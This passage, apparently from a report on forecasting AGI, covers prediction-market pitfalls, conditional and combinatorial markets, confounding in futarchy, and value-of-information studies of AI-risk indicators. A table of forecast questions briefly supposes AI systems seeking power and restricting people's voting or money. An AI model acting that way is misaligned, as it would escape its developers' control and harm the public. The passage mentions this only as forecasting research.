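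It can be easier to change the outcome that settles a contract than to move the contract's price. Astral Codex Ten describes a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. The bet was settled using a map by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid the Yes side, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a staff member. In another case, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase read out a list of words at the end of a call with investors because people had bet on whether the company would say them. A contract on an AGI announcement has the same weakness, since the people who decide whether to make the announcement could also bet on it.

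### Bets by people with inside knowledge

Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, and their bets can move the price to reflect that knowledge. In 2023, AI researchers trading on Manifold revealed a forthcoming public statement on the risk of extinction from AI more than a week early. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, asked for the market to be deleted because the leak might weaken the statement's effect. On Polymarket, someone got 22 of 23 questions about Google's search rankings right and made $1 million, and Astral Codex Ten concludes that the trader must have been a Google insider.

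Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for the other traders but good for people who only want information, because it makes prices more accurate. This is probably true in the last few days before an announcement, but the effect is less clear over several years. An employee may know when the next model is due without knowing whether AGI will arrive in 2029. Outsiders who suspect they are betting against insiders may also stay away, which would reduce trading.

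Companies and exchanges are trying to stop insider trading on prediction markets. The Information described companies scrambling to prevent staff from betting on confidential information, and Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* mentions allegations against employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) and Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026) report on the exchanges' efforts. If these efforts succeed, the markets will be fairer, but prices in AGI markets will reflect less of what the best-informed people know.

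### Who takes part

Traders are not a sample of experts or the public. Parisi writes that the real-money markets are most popular with young men, and most of the volume on Kalshi comes from sports betting. The Manifold markets for 2027 to 2029 each had between 249 and 309 traders, and people who follow AI closely are probably overrepresented among them. If these traders share a mistaken belief about AI, adding more traders like them will not remove it from the price.

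Some traders are AI models. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trade on Manifold under the name CalibratedGhosts. They posted a comment on the 2027 market arguing that they were not AGI, because they could not learn from experience without written notes, and that this was evidence against AGI by 2027. If many accounts run on similar models, their bets will add less information than bets from the same number of independent traders.

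### Paying interest

The most direct remedy for tied-up money is to pay interest on it. Kalshi began doing this on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% annual payment on selected long-dated markets in 2025. Manifold has at times lent traders back part of their stakes, which has a similar effect. Metaculus has no stakes, so it doesn't need to pay interest, but its forecasters still wait years for a score.

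Interest closes the gap completely only if it matches what traders could earn elsewhere. Someone who expects AGI soon may prefer shares in AI companies. If that person expects 10% a year from shares and gets 4% interest on the bet, the gap over four years is 20 cents, compared with 32 cents without interest. An exchange could shrink the gap further by holding the stakes in a stock index fund. These returns don't solve the problem of what money will be worth after AGI, because traders would receive them after AGI too, along with the payout.

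### Chains of short markets

Another proposal is to replace one long market with a chain of one-year contracts, so that nobody has to wait more than a year for a payout. Each contract except the last pays the market price of the next one at the time it expires. The last pays according to whether AGI has arrived.

The weakness of this chain is that each payout depends on what traders believe the following year. Suppose the price is 20 cents and a trader is sure the right figure is 40. If next year's price is 24 cents, the trader earns 20% and has good reason to buy. If next year's traders are just as mistaken and the price is still 20 cents, the trader earns nothing and has to buy again, year after year, until the final contract settles. Prices along the chain can therefore be consistent with one another and all be wrong. The chain works well only if traders expect mistakes to shrink a little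 every year, for example because new evidence about AI keeps coming in.

People have rarely tried such chains. Ordinary markets already provide part of the benefit, since a trader can sell before the deadline. But this requires a buyer at a fair price, and markets on distant AGI dates have few buyers.

### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for a question to resolve by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes choosing forecasters with excellent records, assigning them at random to separate teams, and asking each team to predict the other's median forecast. If one team predicts that the other will give AGI a 35% chance and the other team's median is 30%, the organizers can score the error within days.

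A reciprocal question asks forecasters to predict what other accurate forecasters will conclude. The idea is that an accurate forecaster's best guess will be the answer that careful work leads to. Karger and colleagues recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. They report that, on questions short enough to check, reciprocal scores are highly correlated with scores based on actual outcomes. The method is meant for research tournaments rather than markets, and they admit that it has no objective truth to score against. Two teams would both get perfect scores if they lazily answered 50% or agreed on an answer in advance, so the organizers need rules that make careless guessing and collusion impractical.

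Polymarket uses a related mechanism to settle disputes about outcomes, though not to score forecasts. Owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, and the losing side forfeits coins to the winners. Voters gain by predicting the majority, which is normally the side the facts support. Astral Codex Ten recounts how this failed in a dispute over a mineral deal between the United States and Ukraine. In February 2025 the voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count. In March a group of Yes holders forced a new vote at a quiet time, when Polymarket's staff were out of the office. Two minutes before voting ended, an employee recommended No, then saw that it was too late to change the result and switched to Yes, which won with 99% of the vote.

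Separating the teams makes that kind of coordination harder, but it doesn't protect against an honest mistake that everyone shares. Two teams that rely on the same trend in AI progress may predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly and both be wrong about AGI's arrival by ten years. Karger and colleagues therefore want people to trust reciprocal scores only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict events that can be checked.

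## Using conditional and linked markets

In the invented example, one forecaster gives AGI by a certain date a 60% probability if an indicator event happens and 22.5% if it does not. To get a crowd's estimates, a reader can look at bets that are void unless the indicator event happens, contracts on AGI and the indicator event together, or paired questions on a forecasting platform.

### Bets with a refund

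A conditional bet on AGI pays a dollar if the indicator event happens and AGI arrives by a set date. If the event doesn't happen, the buyer gets the stake back. A trader who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by that date if the event happens should pay up to 60 cents, however unlikely the event is. Dynomight's 2022 blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a similar bet of $9 against $1 that carbon emissions will go up if a climate treaty becomes law. If traders settle on those odds, they think emissions would rise in 90% of the futures with a treaty.

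The refund makes the bet fair, but it also makes mistakes less profitable to correct. Suppose Yes costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of paying out if the condition is met. The trader's expected profit is then 10 cents if the condition is met, but the chance of that is only 20%, so the overall expected profit is 2 cents. A savings account paying 4% earns the same on 50 cents in a year. If the stake is tied up for a year, this trader has no reason to trade while Yes costs between 50 and 67 cents. If it is tied up for four years, that range widens to 32–78 cents.

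*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, also raises this problem, but its example is too pessimistic. Suppose a trader thinks the probability is 80%, pays 50 cents for a contract worth $1 if correct, and has an even chance of a refund. The trader's expected return is 30%, which is more than a savings account at 4% interest earns in five years. The problem is mainly serious when the market's condition is unlikely to be met or the price is only slightly wrong.

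### Dividing one price by another

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, reads conditional probabilities from contracts on combinations of events, such as "war and a troop move". The rule is

P(AGI | event) = P(AGI and event) / P(event)

In the invented example, a contract on both AGI and the event should cost 12 cents, and a contract on the event, with or without AGI, should cost 20 cents. The implied probability of AGI if the event happens is therefore 12/20, or 60%. A contract on AGI, with or without the event, costs 30 cents, so the implied probability of AGI if the event doesn't happen is (30 − 12)/(100 − 20), or 22.5%.

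Dividing the price of the joint contract by the price of the event contract gives a conditional probability, but small price errors change the result a lot when the event is unlikely. If the event trades at 5 cents and the joint contract at 3 cents, the conditional probability is 60%. A one-cent error in the joint contract's price would change that to 40% or 80%. When the event trades at 20 cents, the same error moves the result by only 5 percentage points. Many exchanges have gaps of more than a cent between the best offers to buy and sell, so dividing prices gives little information about unlikely events.

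A trader can also combine these contracts into a bet that is refunded if the indicator event doesn't happen. The trader spends 12 cents on one joint contract and 48 cents on 0.6 of a contract that pays if the event doesn't happen. This 60-cent bet pays a dollar if both the event and AGI happen, 60 cents if the event doesn't happen, and nothing if the event happens without AGI. Seer's *Conditional market* describes a system in which traders pay for conditional shares with shares in the event. This ties up less money, since 0.6 of an event share costs only 12 cents, but a trader who wants the refund still has to buy the 48-cent part.

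### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus asks users for conditional probabilities directly. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In its example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion. Users put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

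Forecasters can answer both branches of a conditional question, but Metaculus scores only the branch that occurs and annuls the other. Careful work on a branch with a 20% chance of occurring therefore counts towards a forecaster's score only one time in five.

Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* gave people more practice with conditional questions. Metaculus posted about 60 of them, one a week, over the 14 months ending in December 2024, and asked for forecasts on both branches. It has also added conditional questions with a date or a number as the answer. One of these could ask when AGI will arrive if some event happens by 2028, and when if it does not.

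### Checking that the prices fit together

Whatever the source of the probabilities, they have to satisfy the law of total probability. With T for the target and I for the indicator event, it is

P(T) = P(T | I) P(I) + P(T | not I) P(not I)

In the invented example, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.3, as required. The overall probability must therefore lie between the two conditional ones. If the estimates for AGI are 30% overall, 35% with the event and 45% without it, at least one of them is wrong.

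Suppose the price of AGI rises to 35 cents while the other prices stay the same. A trader can buy "AGI and the event" for 12 cents, "AGI without the event" for 18 cents and No on AGI for 65 cents. Exactly one of the three will pay a dollar, and together they cost 95 cents. If AGI falls to 25 cents instead, the trader can buy Yes on AGI and the two combinations in which AGI does not arrive, also for 95 cents (25 + 8 + 62).

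With refunded bets the trader needs four purchases. The amounts below are in cents.

| Purchase | Cost | Event and AGI | Event, no AGI | No event, AGI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI if the event happens | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| AGI if it does not | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.375 of a Yes share on the event | 7.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| No on AGI | 65 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
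| Total | 155 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

The trader makes 5 cents whatever happens, but that is a return of only 3.2%, less than a year's interest at 4%.

On Metaculus nobody can profit from an inconsistency. The site takes the median forecast for each question separately, often from different groups of people, so the community's answers can violate the rule even if every individual's answers obey it. Since August 2025, an experimental feature has let users record links between questions. In *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, Hickman (2026) describes a test of whether the links are useful. For each participant who created links, Metaculus would run a bot that used those links to forecast and compare its score with that of a bot without links.

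Individuals can use the rule to find out what they think. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who gives an event a 10% chance without much thought. The expert then estimates the event's probability with and without a related event, and finds that the estimates combine to 13%. This could happen if the related event has a 20% chance, and the main event has a 45% chance with it and a 5% chance without it. Molly does not make the expert's two answers agree, because the difference between them suggests that the related event is worth thinking about.

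### Hanson's market maker

Contracts on combinations of events divide traders among many markets. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and most would have no buyers or sellers at any given moment. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) addresses this problem with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula. A sponsor covers the program's losses.

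If q₁ to qₙ are the numbers of shares sold so far on each of n possible outcomes, the program calculates

C = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ / b)

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / b) / Σ exp(qⱼ / b)

so the prices always add up to a dollar. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the prices. With b = $100 and two outcomes priced at 50 cents each, ten shares in one of them cost $5.12 and raise its price to 52.5 cents.

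If all n outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b ln n. The program therefore collects C − b ln n from traders, and it pays out qᵢ if outcome i happens. C is never smaller than qᵢ, because exp(qᵢ / b) is one of the terms in the sum, so the loss cannot exceed b ln n. With b = $100, the maximum loss is $69 for two outcomes and $139 for four.

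The formula works particularly well for conditional bets. Suppose the four combinations of AGI and the indicator event have the prices from the invented example. A trader thinks AGI has an 80% chance if the event happens, rather than the 60% those prices imply, so she raises "event and AGI" from 12 to 16 cents and lowers "event, no AGI" from 8 to 4 cents. With b = $100, she wins $28.77 if both happen and loses $69.31 if the event happens without AGI. If the event does not happen, she neither wins nor loses, as with a refunded bet, but she still has to set aside enough money to cover the possible loss.

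After the trade, the event still has a 20% chance, and the probability of AGI without the event is still 22.5%. But the overall probability of AGI has risen automatically from 30% to 34%. No one has to notice that the two questions are connected and make a second trade to bring their prices into line. Hanson proved that, with three or more outcomes, only logarithmic rules always leave the probability of the condition unchanged after a conditional trade.

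Adding combinations does not raise the sponsor's maximum loss. For 100 yes-or-no questions and b = $100, that loss is $6,931 whether the questions have separate markets or share one market that covers every combination. But the prices are hard to compute. A hundred questions have more than 10³⁰ combinations, and Hanson notes that updating the prices is NP-complete in the worst case, which puts it in a class of problems known for computing times that grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.

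Programmers can reduce the work with a Bayes net, a diagram that records which questions depend directly on which others. AGI and ten yes-or-no indicators have 2,048 possible combinations, but if each indicator is linked only to AGI, 21 numbers describe them all: the probability of AGI and two conditional probabilities per indicator. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe a market of this kind, DAGGRE, in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. It ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions on foreign affairs at a time and 300 users a month. They planned around 1,000 questions for its successor, a combinatorial market on science and technology that Laskey, Hanson and colleagues describe in *SciCast*. A US intelligence research agency funded both markets.

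If the indicators depend on one another, as AI revenue and spending on computing surely do, the diagram needs more links and the computation gets harder. Approximating the probabilities is risky, because Hanson (2003) warns in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that errors in calculating them can turn the market maker into a "money pump", with traders repeatedly buying from it at one price and selling back at a higher one.

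### Superintelligence before general AI?

The 2026 Metaculus list gives 3 September 2027 as the median date for weakly general AI. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2021) covers the time from then until the first superintelligent AI, for which the 2026 list gives a median of 28.1 months. Adding this to the first date puts superintelligent AI in early January 2030, ten months before the same list's date for general AI, 8 November 2030.

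It looks impossible for superintelligent AI to arrive before general AI. The question defines superintelligent AI as a system that can match or beat the best humans of 2021 at any task they could do, including sport, cooking and Nobel-level science, or can learn to do so within a week. Such a system could presumably assemble a model Ferrari, so it should also meet the definition of general AI.

Medians, however, don't add up the way averages do. If weak AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years, and superintelligence is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 10, each median is 2 years, and adding them gives 4. But if the two waits are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11. The total is long if either wait is long, which happens in five of the nine cases.

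The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. The middle half of the forecast for the gap between general AI and superintelligence runs from 8.45 to 117 months, with the upper end much further from the median than the lower end. In a forecast from mid-2025, users gave a 12.1% chance that the gap would last more than 50 years. A rough calculation puts the median date for superintelligence around the end of 2031. It fits smooth curves to the 2026 figures and assumes that the wait for general AI and the gap after it are independent.

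But the two waits are probably not independent, because both are likely to be short if AI research is going quickly. If a longer first wait always came with a longer second wait, the medians would add exactly and the contradiction would return. The median implied by the forecasts is probably between January 2030 and the end of 2031, so skewed distributions could explain all of the mismatch or only part of it.

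Differences between the forecasters may explain the rest. About 1,900 people had forecast the date of general AI, but only 357 had forecast the gap, and this smaller group may expect faster progress. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers for years. The criteria also matter, because a superintelligent AI could exist for months before anyone gave it the required two-hour Turing test and model-kit assembly task.

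The mismatch was larger in October 2025. Forecasts of weak AGI in October 2027 and a further 32.8 months until general AI implied a date of July 2030, but the median forecast for general AI was June 2033. Over the following year, the mismatch shrank from about three years to ten months, mostly because the forecast for general AI moved earlier. The mismatch in 2025 gave some reason to doubt the 2033 date, but it could not alone show which of the three forecasts was wrong.

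### Forecasts of the world after AGI

Metaculus also asks what will happen five years after AGI. In the 2026 list, the median forecast for annual world economic growth at that point is 7.41%, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 3.38% to 11.6%. The economy would double in under ten years at 7.41% growth, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Only 35 people had answered, so a few more answers could shift the median. A year or so earlier, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth* (2024) stood at 9.45% with 32 forecasters, and the upper quartile was 23.3%, twice as high as in 2026. The forecast of 39.7% for the US employment rate came from 28 people.

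The growth question closes on 1 January 2036, so AGI must arrive by the end of 2030 for the five years to pass in time. Unless Metaculus extends the question, there is about an even chance that nobody will be scored on it, because the median forecast for general AI is November 2030. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to describe growth after an early AGI, which might affect the economy differently from a late one.

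In early 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021), which asks about the first year in which the world economy grows by 25%, was 4.16 years after AGI. This can be consistent with 7.41% growth in the fifth year if the growth question means an average over five years, since four years of 3% growth and one of 25% average 7.1%. If it means growth in the fifth year alone, the two answers seem to conflict.

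Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public to forecast US economic growth. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% a year. Experts expected about 4% if AI progressed rapidly and became better than people at many mental and physical tasks. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Predicting AGI's arrival more accurately would therefore do little, by itself, to improve forecasts of its effect on growth.

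To estimate AGI's effect on growth from these figures, a reader would also need the growth rate that forecasters expect without AGI, and would have to assume that futures with and without AGI are otherwise alike.

### When a pause seems to bring AGI closer

Suppose the event in the invented example is a government-ordered pause in AI training. The conditional prices would be 60% for AGI by the date if there is a pause and 22.5% if there isn't. A minister who read these prices as cause and effect would conclude that pausing speeds up AGI.

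The explanation could be that governments order pauses when AI progress alarms them, and such progress is also a sign that AGI is near. The following 100 imaginary futures give the same prices.

| | Futures | With AGI by the date | Share with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming progress, pause | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Alarming progress, no pause | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Slower progress, pause | 2 | 0 | 0% |
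| Slower progress, no pause | 68 | 8 | 12% |

The pause makes AGI by the date less likely whether progress is alarming or slower. If governments paused training in all 100 futures, AGI would arrive by the date in about 20, and if they never did, in about 33. Alarming progress is a confounder, a common cause of the pause and AGI. Statisticians write P(T | do(I)) for the probability of T when someone makes I happen. If I is the pause and T is AGI by the date, P(T | I) is 60%, but P(T | do(I)) is 20%.

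The 2015 blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point with an invented market on a nuclear attack. Traders gave an attack a one in three chance if Hillary Clinton became president, but only because her election and the attack both depended on whether Kim Jong Un was still in power in North Korea.

### Dynomight's criticism and Hanson's replies

The distinction between correlation and causation matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose the goals and conditional markets choose the policies. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that these markets cannot choose policies properly because their prices reflect what is correlated with a decision, while the decision-maker needs to know what it would cause. For example, Tesla's shares might trade lower in a market conditional on Elon Musk's dismissal because a falling share price could lead the board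 to fire him. Making the market about a dismissal next week and the share price in six months rules out that explanation. But a dismissal might still lower the forecast by revealing that the chair hates Musk and plans to hurt the company in other ways.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't help either, according to Dynomight. Suppose whoever runs a market on two coins flips the one with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the bets on it will be refunded. If they discover that it always lands heads, the bets will pay.

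Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this experiment with coin B's nature due to be revealed a day before the market closed. Traders pushed coin B to about 90%.

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem if bets are void below a certain price. Two people can agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. No payout depends on what they disagree about, so both will bid the same amount despite their different beliefs about the effect of the decision.

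In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both this experiment and a harder version produce badly biased prices. In the harder version, the market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal, and nobody knows which. A buyer of coin B at price U then breaks even when U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U), which gives 74 cents. Coin A's price is only 60 cents, so if the market closes early, coin B gets flipped even though it is the worse coin.

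Hanson's defense is that the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set prices and before someone decides. The remedy is to let people with inside information trade, and to announce the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that traders need not fear it will rest on information they lack. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organizers can hold a new market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that even when the decision-makers know more than the traders, the market recommends the wrong option in only a minority of cases.

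These remedies could work for a company choosing a chief executive, but they are harder to apply to a pause in AI training, because officials might act on secret test results and the exchanges are trying to keep insiders out. The newsletter's defense of futarchy is that every system of government fails under conditions designed to break it, and that real decisions rarely involve a secret with known odds and a scheduled reveal. This is a fair reply to the coin example, but a decision about AI could easily come close to those conditions if a laboratory is about to finish testing a new model.

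### Conditions chosen by chance

Random decisions remove confounding for the same reason that random assignment does in a medical trial. Dynomight's 2022 post suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the market prices if desired. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Since the die roll and coin flip don't depend on AI progress, the price for "AGI if the coin orders a pause" should be 20 cents in the example with pauses, the same as P(T | do(I)).

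However, the bet on a pause now stands only one time in 40, so traders have little reason to tie up money in it. Even if the wait were only a year, a trader who puts the probability at 20% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would buy Yes only at 8 cents or less, and No only if Yes cost more than 69 cents. Organizers could reduce the problem by running many such markets at once and letting traders use the same money in all of them, since nearly all the bets will be refunded.

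Few governments would let a coin flip decide whether to pause AI training. Hanson proposes a milder version, in which the decision-maker randomly cancels about 5% of the changes it has approved. In the table above, governments order a pause in 20 futures. If they carry it out, AGI arrives by the date in 60% of those futures. If the pauses were randomly canceled, AGI would arrive by then in about 76%. A market on "AGI if an approved pause is randomly canceled" would therefore help measure the effect of a pause in the futures where governments want one, but not in the other 80.

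A close vote can sometimes replace deliberate randomization, because chance can decide the result. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of election markets that count only if the vote is almost tied. A market on AI could apply only if a bill to pause training passed or failed by one or two votes. The two outcomes would then come from nearly identical political situations, although a narrow defeat might itself lead companies to slow down.

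Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* suggests asking forecasters directly how much an action would change an outcome. Nobody can observe the answer, since the action either happens or doesn't, so judging the forecasts would require a method such as reciprocal scoring.

Someone who only wants to forecast AGI doesn't need to separate correlation from causation. In the invented example, a pause should raise the forecast from 30% to 60% because it is a sign of alarming progress, even though the pause itself delays AGI. A minister deciding whether to order the pause should instead compare 33% with 20%. Forecasters should still ask why pauses and AGI are correlated, because the correlation can change. If a new law required a pause every year regardless of progress, a pause would no longer be a sign of alarming progress, and the right forecast would be 20%.

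## Choosing indicators and testing whether they track AGI

Forecasters can choose from hundreds of questions about AI, but the answers to most of them would barely change a forecast of AGI. They can use conditional probabilities from markets, conditional pairs or their own judgment to calculate how much each answer would change the forecast.

### Value of information

The value of information of a question is the amount by which, on average, its answer would reduce uncertainty about the target. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a target with probability p, it is

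H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%, and it is zero when p is 0% or 100%. With T for the target and I for the indicator event, the value of information is

H(P(T)) − P(I) H(P(T | I)) − P(not I) H(P(T | not I))

In the invented example, the forecast of 30% has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast rises to 60% and the entropy to 0.97 bits. Otherwise the forecast falls to 22.5% and the entropy to 0.77 bits. The weighted average of these two entropies is 0.81 bits, so learning the answer to the question would reduce the entropy by about 0.07 bits on average, or 8% of the initial uncertainty.

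If the event happens, the forecaster becomes less certain, because 60% is closer to 50% than 30% is. A single answer can increase entropy like this, although the average entropy over all possible answers can't rise. The expected Brier score also improves, from 0.21 to 0.19.

The event would double the forecast, but it probably won't happen, and its absence changes the forecast by only 7.5 points. Learning whether it happens therefore removes only 8% of the initial uncertainty on average. If it had a 1% chance instead of 20%, and would still raise the forecast to 60%, the figure would be just 0.3%. Learning about events that are almost sure to happen also removes little uncertainty. For the record in the earlier example, which is 95% likely to be broken if AGI is near and 90% likely if it is not, the figure is 0.6%. For an event that is equally likely with or without AGI, it is zero, however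 uncertain the outcome is.

### Asking experts for better questions

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions with a high value of information by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this forecast a lot, usually starting with one by 2030 and continuing with later ones. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

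The team turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, then about 20 minutes on each question from a shorter list. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus. From their answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated what share of the uncertainty about extinction each question would resolve on average, the same kind of figure as the 8% in the invented example.

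The interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

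The table shows the five best interview questions and two popular ones. The last column comes from a separate group of 11 experts who were worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question.

| Event | Probability, superforecasters | Uncertainty resolved, superforecasters | Uncertainty resolved, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
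| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, the internet or housing | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 39% | 1.37% | 0.18% |
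| AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 (popular question) | 43% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 (popular question) | 53% | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The order of the questions means little, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The 3.55% in the second row depends almost entirely on one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's probability of extinction therefore came from futures in which the event happens, which works out to 25% of their uncertainty resolved under the entropy formula. The average uncertainty resolved for the other seven was about 0.5%.

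The comparison with popular questions was also somewhat unfair. Most of the interview questions had reached the shortlist because they did well in the first round, often with the same eight superforecasters, whereas the team had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. The first round was a poor guide to which questions would be informative for the experts. Colleagues who knew the experts' views had rated the questions on their behalf, but the experts' second most informative question for 2030 was one the team had picked at random from the bottom half.

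People may also misjudge how they would react to news. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in the first half of 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would.

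### Extinction is a different target

The study's main limitation for AGI forecasting is that it measured information about extinction by 2100, not about when AGI will arrive. Finding out whether AI matches human intelligence before 2040 would teach the superforecasters almost nothing about extinction, but it would teach someone forecasting AGI a great deal, because the two questions are nearly the same. An expert verdict on pathogens might help forecast extinction without helping forecast AGI. The interview method could work for AGI, but the interviews would have to be repeated with AGI as the target.

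Even for extinction, the same event can raise one group's estimate and lower another's. One such event was that by 2070 there would still be no AI that both performs well on tests of general ability and shows signs of being aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. If that happened, the experts would multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters by 0.8. The superforecasters may have thought that if there was no aligned AGI by then, there was probably no AGI at all.

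In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI-risk skeptics and worried experts together to examine why they disagree, and asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills many people or does great damage. The institute reports in a comment on the conditional-trees results that the worried group would lower its probability of disaster after such events, mostly because they could make people take the danger more seriously. Yet the experts in the conditional-trees study, many of whom had similar views, would almost double their probability of extinction if AI systems kept people from voting or using their money. A major AI accident could be just as ambiguous for AGI forecasts, since it might indicate very capable AI but also lead to rules that slow development.

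Answers to near-term questions may do little to settle such disagreements. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. If revenue from deep learning kept doubling every two years, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 2.5, to about 0.6%, and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.2, to about 20%. The two groups would still be far apart.

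### Five tests for an indicator

A value of information is only as reliable as the estimated probabilities behind it, so forecasters also have to examine the connection between the indicator and AGI. Five questions help:

- Does AGI imply the indicator? If AGI could easily arrive without the event, its absence is weak evidence. In the invented example, the event happens in only 12 of the 30 futures with AGI.
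- Does the indicator imply AGI? In the invented example, the event happens in 20 futures, and AGI doesn't arrive by the date in eight of them.
- Does it move early enough? A question that resolves in 2050 can't help a government decide what to do in 2027, however informative the answer will be.
- Can anyone game it? A company may be able to change the number without getting any closer to AGI.
- Does its meaning stay fixed? If the way of measuring changes, a rise or fall may have nothing to do with AI progress.

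An indicator can be valuable even if it fails one of the first two tests. Suppose an event happens in all 30 futures with AGI and in 35 of the 70 without it. Seeing the event would raise the forecast from 30% to only 46%, but its absence would rule AGI out. Learning whether the event happened would resolve 27% of the uncertainty, more than three times as much as the question in the main example.

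### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a stricter test for a similar problem. Finding out whether a drug helps patients live longer can take years, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumor size, which researchers expect to predict survival. A correlation between the surrogate and survival isn't enough. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats have a higher death rate, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A large trial then found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them had a higher death rate than patients on a placebo.

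In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last condition means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their forecast of the outcome.

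In AI, the equivalent of a treatment could be a new method of developing models. If M is the method, the last condition is

P(T | I, M) = P(T | I)

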